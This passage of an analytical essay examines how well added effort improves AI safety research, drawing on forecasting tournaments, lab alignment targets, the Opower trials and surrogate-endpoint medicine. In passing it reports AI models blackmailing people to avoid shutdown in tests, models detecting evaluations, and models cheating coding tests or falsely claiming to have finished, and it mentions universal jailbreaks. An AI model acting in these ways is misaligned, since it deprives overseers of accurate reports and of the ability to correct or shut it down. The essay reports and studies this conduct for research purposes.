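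Both groups made the opposite mistake about climate technology, predicting too much progress. Experts expected machines to capture 0.60 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024 and superforecasters expected 0.32 million, but the actual figure was 0.01 million. Safety progress may be more like carbon capture than like AI benchmarks, since safety and carbon capture both depend on people paying to prevent harm rather than on competition to sell a better product. The robustness result fits that idea, but it is only one result, and carbon capture depends on building large plants as well as on research.

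Individual forecasters in the tournament did no better than two simple algorithms, one that assumed no change and one that extended the current trend. The median forecast was more accurate than individual forecasts by about one standard deviation, but it did not clearly beat the trend algorithm.

The tournament also compared forecasters' short-run accuracy with their views on long-run risks, and the correlations were all close to zero. A funder who picks forecasters for their record on benchmarks therefore has little reason to trust them more on whether alignment will be solved by 2050.

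The institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) repeatedly surveys experts about the future of AI. One question asked which of three scenarios, slow, moderate or rapid progress, would best match reality. A commenter on *Introducing LEAP* pointed out that the institute had reported the answers as the probabilities of the scenarios, even though the best match of the three could still be a poor description of what happened. The institute agreed to correct the report. The commenter also suspected that the answers were not probabilities at all, in which case a Brier score would be meaningless. A safety survey that asked experts to choose between "unsolved", "partly solved" and "solved" could have the same problems.

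### FAR.AI on adversarial robustness

FAR.AI's *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023) takes a position on a question close to the one in Steinhardt's contest. It observes that safety researchers had often assumed adversarial robustness would be solved naturally, and warns that even the most advanced systems are still vulnerable, which causes serious problems for existing alignment proposals.

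Later evidence mostly supports the warning. FAR.AI's own *Exploring Scaling Trends in LLM Robustness* (2024), part of the Howe project, found little or no benefit from model size alone. UK AISI, which is independent of FAR.AI, was still finding universal jailbreaks in every system it tested.

A formal score would depend on what counts as solved. The sceptics would be right if the question were whether experts can still defeat the best models' safeguards, but they might be wrong if it were whether the time required had risen tenfold, since the time AISI needed for biological misuse rose about fortyfold between two models. A funder most needs to know whether the improvement came from deliberate work on safeguards or would have happened without it, which neither question addresses. Finding out would require a forecast for increasingly capable models with the same defensive budget.

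### Targets set by laboratories

Laboratory leaders have also set public deadlines for safety research. In July 2023, OpenAI said it aimed to solve the core technical challenges of aligning superintelligent systems within four years. That deadline, July 2027, is seven months away. OpenAI dissolved the team responsible in May 2024, after both its leaders left.

This target is the closest of these examples to a conditional forecast, because OpenAI pledged a fifth of its secured compute to meeting it. But OpenAI has not shown that it spent the compute as promised, and the planned team existed for less than a year. If the problem is still unsolved in July 2027, we will learn little about how it would have responded to the full effort. If OpenAI announces success, outsiders will have to decide what the "core technical challenges" were, because OpenAI named no test or independent judge.

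Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said in 2025 that the company aimed for interpretability to reliably detect most problems in models by 2027. "By 2027" could mean the start of that year, less than four weeks away, or the end of it. "Most problems" is harder to define because nobody has a complete list of what can go wrong inside a model. A resolver could use the test with planted behaviours described earlier, but a high score would not show how many natural problems the same methods miss.

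Both statements are targets, and neither came with a probability. A company may announce a goal it thinks it has a 30 per cent chance of reaching, because an ambitious goal motivates staff and attracts recruits. Missing it would not make the company a bad forecaster. The companies could make such goals useful as evidence by publishing a probability of success and an assumed budget with each one.

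### How far the record goes

These sources give results for nine safety-related questions: one on robust accuracy, three on paper counts, three on OpenAI's risk levels and the two short-titled Metaculus questions. Only the robust accuracy question measured progress on a safety problem. The leaderboard adds outcomes for that problem on three later dates, but they belong to the same series, so they aren't independent tests. None of the nine questions was conditional on a stated level of effort.

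The errors so far suggest that forecasters overestimate progress on safety and underestimate progress on capability. The evidence on safety is very thin because it is a single result, which would fall below the median forecast half the time even if forecasters had no bias. The evidence on capability is stronger, but the bias may be fading. In the 2025 survey, the median forecast was almost exactly right on two of five capability benchmarks and too high on a third. Accuracy also varies among forecasters. When Steinhardt scored forecasts for June 2023, Hypermind's were again far too low on MMLU, while those from Metaculus and Steinhardt were well calibrated.

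The forecasting record also fits the tendency to ask about problems that already have a good test. Robust accuracy had a public leaderboard in 2021, but deception and sycophancy had nothing comparable. The robustness question was no longer in the published scores after one year, while the questions on MATH and MMLU remained.

How much optimistic forecasts mislead a funder depends on the kind of error. In the earlier example, forecasters expected a method to identify 30 per cent of planted behaviours with $10 million and 38 per cent with $20 million. If both figures are 3 points too high, the extra money still adds 8 points. If both are 10 per cent too high, it adds 7.3 points and the elasticity is unchanged. But if forecasters are right about the lower budget and overestimate only what the extra money can do, the true gain could be close to zero. The contest asked for one forecast per date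 and didn't specify a budget, so the forecasters' error on robustness could be any of these three kinds.

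## Whether results on measurable problems carry over to the rest

All the designs so far need a score that measures progress on a problem, and many safety problems don't have one. Those that do may respond unusually well to effort. If so, a funder who applies the measured returns to the whole field will expect too much from new spending.

### How the choice of problems biases the estimate

Suppose there are 100 equally important safety problems with an average elasticity of 0.3. Researchers have good tests for 20 of them, and those 20 have an average elasticity of 0.6. The other 80 must then average 0.225.

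| Problems | Elasticity | Extra progress from doubling effort | Effort needed for 50% more progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 with a score | 0.6 | 52% | 2 times as much |
| 80 without a score | 0.225 | 17% | 6 times as much |

Across all 100 problems, doubling effort adds about 24 per cent on average, less than half of what one would predict from a flawless study of the 20. Studying the same 20 more closely would not help, because if the elasticity of the other 80 could be anything from 0 to 0.6, the average for the whole field could be anything from 0.12 to 0.6.

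In general, the expected overstatement is

Cov(s, e) / mean(s)

where e is a problem's elasticity and s is the chance that researchers study it. In the example the covariance is 0.06 and the mean chance is 0.2, which gives the gap of 0.3. The bias disappears if researchers choose problems for reasons unrelated to elasticity.

Results on measurable problems probably don't carry over to the rest. A quick test lets a team try many ideas, but Chen and colleagues note that harder failures may appear only during days of work by an AI agent. A team with a 30-minute test can run 240 trials in the time a five-day test takes. Researchers also look for problems that give them feedback. Nanda, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, describe how their team at Google DeepMind gave up ambitious reverse-engineering of models for problems on which it could measure progress.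 Jack Lindsey's *Interpretability team priorities update* (2026) describes a similar move by Anthropic's interpretability team, towards work likely to help safety within 18 months. These may be good decisions, but they make the measurable problems less typical of the rest.

Results on measurable problems could also understate how much added effort would help elsewhere. Researchers may have used up the easy gains on popular benchmarks, in which case added effort could produce more progress on a neglected problem than on a well-studied one.

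### Early sites in an energy-saving programme

Economists have measured this kind of bias where many sites tried the same programme. The company Opower mails households reports that compare their energy use with their neighbours'. *Site Selection Bias in Program Evaluation* (Allcott, 2015) analyses 111 randomised trials of these reports, covering 8.6 million American households. The reports cut electricity use by about 1.7 per cent in the first ten trials and by an average of 1.26 per cent in the next 101.

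The first ten trials included 508,000 households in total, so chance doesn't explain the gap. Adjusting for differences between households, such as electric heating or home size, didn't help either. The adjusted predictions for the later sites were 0.41 or 0.66 percentage points too high, depending on the method, and they didn't correlate with the results at individual sites.

Allcott traced the gap to who joined early. Utilities in richer and more environmentalist areas adopted the programme sooner, and their customers responded more. Many utilities also began with the households that used the most electricity. The academic experiment that inspired the programme was even less typical. It covered about 300 homes in a wealthy Californian suburb and found effects three to six times as large as those in the first ten trials.

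Early results in safety research are likely to overstate the effect of added effort for similar reasons. The first teams to run a dose experiment will probably be skilled and working on a problem they know well. The gap between early and later results may even be larger than Opower's, since every Opower site received much the same treatment, whereas deception and jailbreaks are different problems.

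None of this is a reason to go back to historical data instead of running experiments. Allcott found that randomised results from other sites predicted a site's true effect better than a non-randomised estimate from the site itself.

### When a better marker means worse health

A score can also improve without the thing it stands for improving. Medical researchers use the term "surrogate endpoint" for a marker they measure in place of an outcome patients care about, such as survival. After a heart attack, people with frequent irregular heartbeats are more likely to die, so doctors used to prescribe drugs that suppress those beats. The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial, whose full results appeared in 1991, tested two of them, encainide and flecainide, on patients whose irregular beats the drugs had already suppressed. After an average of ten months, 63 of the 755 patients on the drugs had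 died (8.3 per cent), compared with 26 of the 743 on a placebo (3.5 per cent).

The statistician Ross Prentice had set out the usual condition for a valid surrogate in 1989. The marker must predict the outcome, and it must also capture the treatment's whole effect:

P(outcome | marker, treatment) = P(outcome | marker)

Once a doctor knows the marker, also knowing which treatment the patient had should not improve the prediction of the patient's outcome. The heart drugs did not meet this requirement because they also caused fatal rhythm disturbances that the marker did not reflect.

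For a safety benchmark to be a valid surrogate, models with the same score must fail equally often in real use, whatever method produced the score. A correlation across existing models cannot establish this, because most of them were not trained to do well on that benchmark. In Chen and colleagues' searches, gains carried over to new tests when agents had to improve several benchmarks at once, but not when they had only one. This suggests that a varied set of tests makes a better surrogate.

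The condition is hard to check, as an example from AI shows. In *Alignment is not solved* (2026), Jan Leike, an alignment researcher at Anthropic, reports that a few simple additions to training cut "agentic misalignment", which includes blackmailing people to avoid being shut down, to essentially zero from Claude Sonnet 4.5 onwards. But in the talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* (2025), Neel Nanda pointed out that Sonnet 4.5 had detected that it was being tested. Anthropic later found and removed a dataset that had increased Opus 4.5's test awareness, and the finished model was both less test-aware and less misaligned. Leike concludes that test awareness explains little of the improvement. This is the right kind of evidence, though it comes from one company studying its own models.

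### Errors that reviewers miss

Some research can't even be graded reliably. *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026), a paper from UK AISI, describes "hard-to-supervise fuzzy tasks", which have no clear criteria for success and on which human judgement is systematically wrong. One example is deciding what a test on a weak model implies about a stronger model that nobody can safely test. Another is combining evidence from studies that share hidden assumptions.

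An example shows why the second task matters. If ten studies each have a 30 per cent chance of clearing a model that is secretly pursuing its own goals, and their errors are independent, the chance that all ten clear it is about 1 in 170,000. But if all ten rest on one assumption that has a 5 per cent chance of being wrong, and all would clear the model if that assumption were wrong, the chance is at least 1 in 20. An eleventh study built on the same assumption would barely reduce that chance.

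Bowkis and colleagues expect AI researchers to make such errors harder to catch. Training on human approval removes the mistakes that reviewers notice and leaves the ones they miss. Copies of one model tend to make the same mistakes. They also produce more papers than people can read carefully. In most sciences, later work exposes mistakes, but an over-optimistic safety assessment could lead a company to deploy a dangerous model before anyone finds the mistake.

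The paper's evidence comes from failures that are still fairly easy to catch. Given impossible coding tasks, Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45 per cent of the time, and GPT-5.5 falsely reported finishing in 29 per cent of samples. The paper doesn't estimate how often subtler errors would go unnoticed. If unnoticed errors are common, a response curve based on reviewers' opinions could keep rising after real progress had stopped.

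### Two replies

One reply is that progress on scored problems frees people to work on the others. Leike argued in January 2026, four months before the UK AISI paper, that decisions requiring research taste take up only a small fraction of the time spent on alignment research, so automating the engineering would let researchers get much more done even if AI never acquired good taste.

Suppose judgement takes 10 per cent of researchers' time and AI makes the other 90 per cent of their work ten times as fast. A project then takes 19 per cent as long, which is like having 5.3 times as many researchers. At the elasticity of 0.225 in the earlier example, that would raise progress on the unscored problems by about 45 per cent. In an informal poll in late 2025, Anthropic's alignment managers were willing to give up 10 to 25 per cent of their staff to keep their AI tools, implying they thought the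 tools made each person 11 to 33 per cent more productive. That is a much smaller gain, though AI has improved a lot since then.

The reply works only if researchers spend the saved time on hard problems rather than on more scored ones. A commenter on Leike's essay also doubted that anyone can separate judgement from engineering, because writing code involves dozens of small decisions about what to plot and which patterns to flag.

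The other reply is that researchers can devise ways to score progress on hard problems. Leike notes that researchers have already done this for weak-to-strong supervision. For other areas, he suggests writing a rubric and revising it until agents can no longer exploit it easily. Chen and colleagues propose a tool that would turn a few examples of a newly discovered failure into a realistic test, but they accept that their results may not extend to work that is hard to supervise. Bowkis and colleagues warn that if agents write the measures, any hidden flaw in those measures will spread to all research that optimises them.

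Leike is more optimistic than ever about alignment, partly because he thinks people need only build a model that they can trust and that does alignment research as well as they do. That model can then work on aligning superintelligence. But he writes in the same essay that Anthropic made little progress on hard fuzzy tasks, although they were a focus of its research on supervising AI for a good part of 2025. This is one of the few reports of what effort achieved on such problems. It is discouraging, but it doesn't include the number of hours spent and has no comparison group.

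Leike's colleague Evan Hubinger (2025), in *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, agrees that most current models are pretty well aligned but remains very worried about future ones, partly about whether training carries over to new situations. Lindsey writes that alignment training often generalises poorly, and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. In an essay quoted in Manton Reece's *Alignment and distrust* (2026), OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki calls generalisation the fundamental challenge of alignment, because more capable models work in settings less and less like their training.

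These statements are about trained behaviour, but they have implications for returns to effort. If a fix works only near its training examples, researchers need a new fix for each setting, and a study of one setting will overstate what the same effort achieves across all of them. The safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt is more hopeful about effort overall. Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved* quotes his view that "risk is very elastic to how much people try". He has not measured this, and he counts international coordination as well as research as effort.

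### Problems that may need one insight

Some problems may stay unsolved until someone has a particular idea. An experiment on such a problem will usually find no return to effort, even if the return is large. Suppose each team has a 1 per cent chance of finding the idea in a year. Twenty teams have an 18 per cent chance between them, and 40 teams have a 33 per cent chance, so doubling effort nearly doubles the chance of success. But in both cases the most likely result is that no team finds the idea. If 20 teams all fail in a year, the data are compatible with any annual chance per team up to about 14 per cent.

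An experimenter can learn more by looking at intermediate steps. In an invented example, agents try to rediscover an idea people have already had, and every successful run passes through the same halfway step.

| Hours per run | Runs | Reached the halfway step | Found the idea |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 100 | 30 | 4 |
| 40 | 100 | 60 | 13 |

The elasticity of full success is 0.85, with a 95 per cent interval from about 0.1 to 1.6. The elasticity of reaching the halfway step is 0.5, with a much narrower interval of about 0.25 to 0.75. But the halfway step is itself a surrogate and may not be a valid one. Among the runs that reached it, 13 per cent of those given 10 hours went on to succeed, compared with 22 per cent of those given 40. If that difference is not due to chance, the extra hours also helped after the halfway step, and the halfway estimate misses part of their effect.

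When nobody has solved a problem, the experimenter doesn't know which steps lead toward a solution. Nineteenth-century physicists widely believed that light travelled through an invisible medium, the aether. Scoring them on how much they learned about the aether would have rewarded work in the wrong direction, and might have counted the 1887 Michelson–Morley experiment, which helped to discredit the idea, as a failure. A safer measure of progress is the number of approaches a team has ruled out for reasons that others can check.

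### Testing whether results carry over

Bowkis and colleagues suggest testing AI researchers on completed research that is too recent for the model to know about. An experimenter could give agents the notes and code from before the discovery, vary their hours, and ask reviewers who don't know the answer to judge the reports. Comparing the reviews with the known answer gives two response curves, one for convincing work and one for correct work. These results are invented:

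| Hours per report | Accepted by reviewers | Accepted and correct | Accepted but wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 50% | 35% | 15% |
| 160 | 85% | 45% | 40% |

The elasticity is 0.19 for accepted reports and 0.09 for correct ones, so an analyst who relied on reviewers would overstate the return by a factor of about two. However, such a test includes only problems that people have solved, so the results may still be too favourable for unsolved problems.

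To help explain why progress on scored problems responds well to added effort, organisers could take problems with good tests and let only half the teams see their results as they work. If elasticity were 0.6 with this feedback and 0.25 without it, the feedback would explain most of the advantage, and building tests for other problems would be worthwhile. If it were 0.6 in both groups, the scored problems would probably be easier to begin with, and a new test for a hard problem might only show that added effort yields little progress.

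The most direct remedy for selection is to choose the problems at random. A funder could list 40 problems that have no score, draw ten, pay people to write tests for them, and run the same dose experiment on each. Before the experiments began, analysts would register the elasticity they expected from earlier studies. Suppose the test writers succeed on six problems, whose elasticity averages 0.3, and fail on the other four. If those four could have any elasticity from 0 to 0.6, the average for unscored problems lies between 0.18 and 0.42, before allowing for chance. That range is still wide, but it is less than half as wide as the initial range of 0 to 0.6.

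Studies also need repeating on larger models. Chen and colleagues found that their agents' methods still worked on models 1.8 to 4.7 times as large. This shows that a fix can carry over to larger models, but not that added effort to find fixes would produce as much progress on them. To test that, researchers would have to repeat the whole search at each model size with the same budgets, and predict the result at the largest size from the results at smaller ones. Even then, they could not test models that people no longer understand. Leike describes current alignment work as "on easy mode" because researchers can still read and follow what their models produce.
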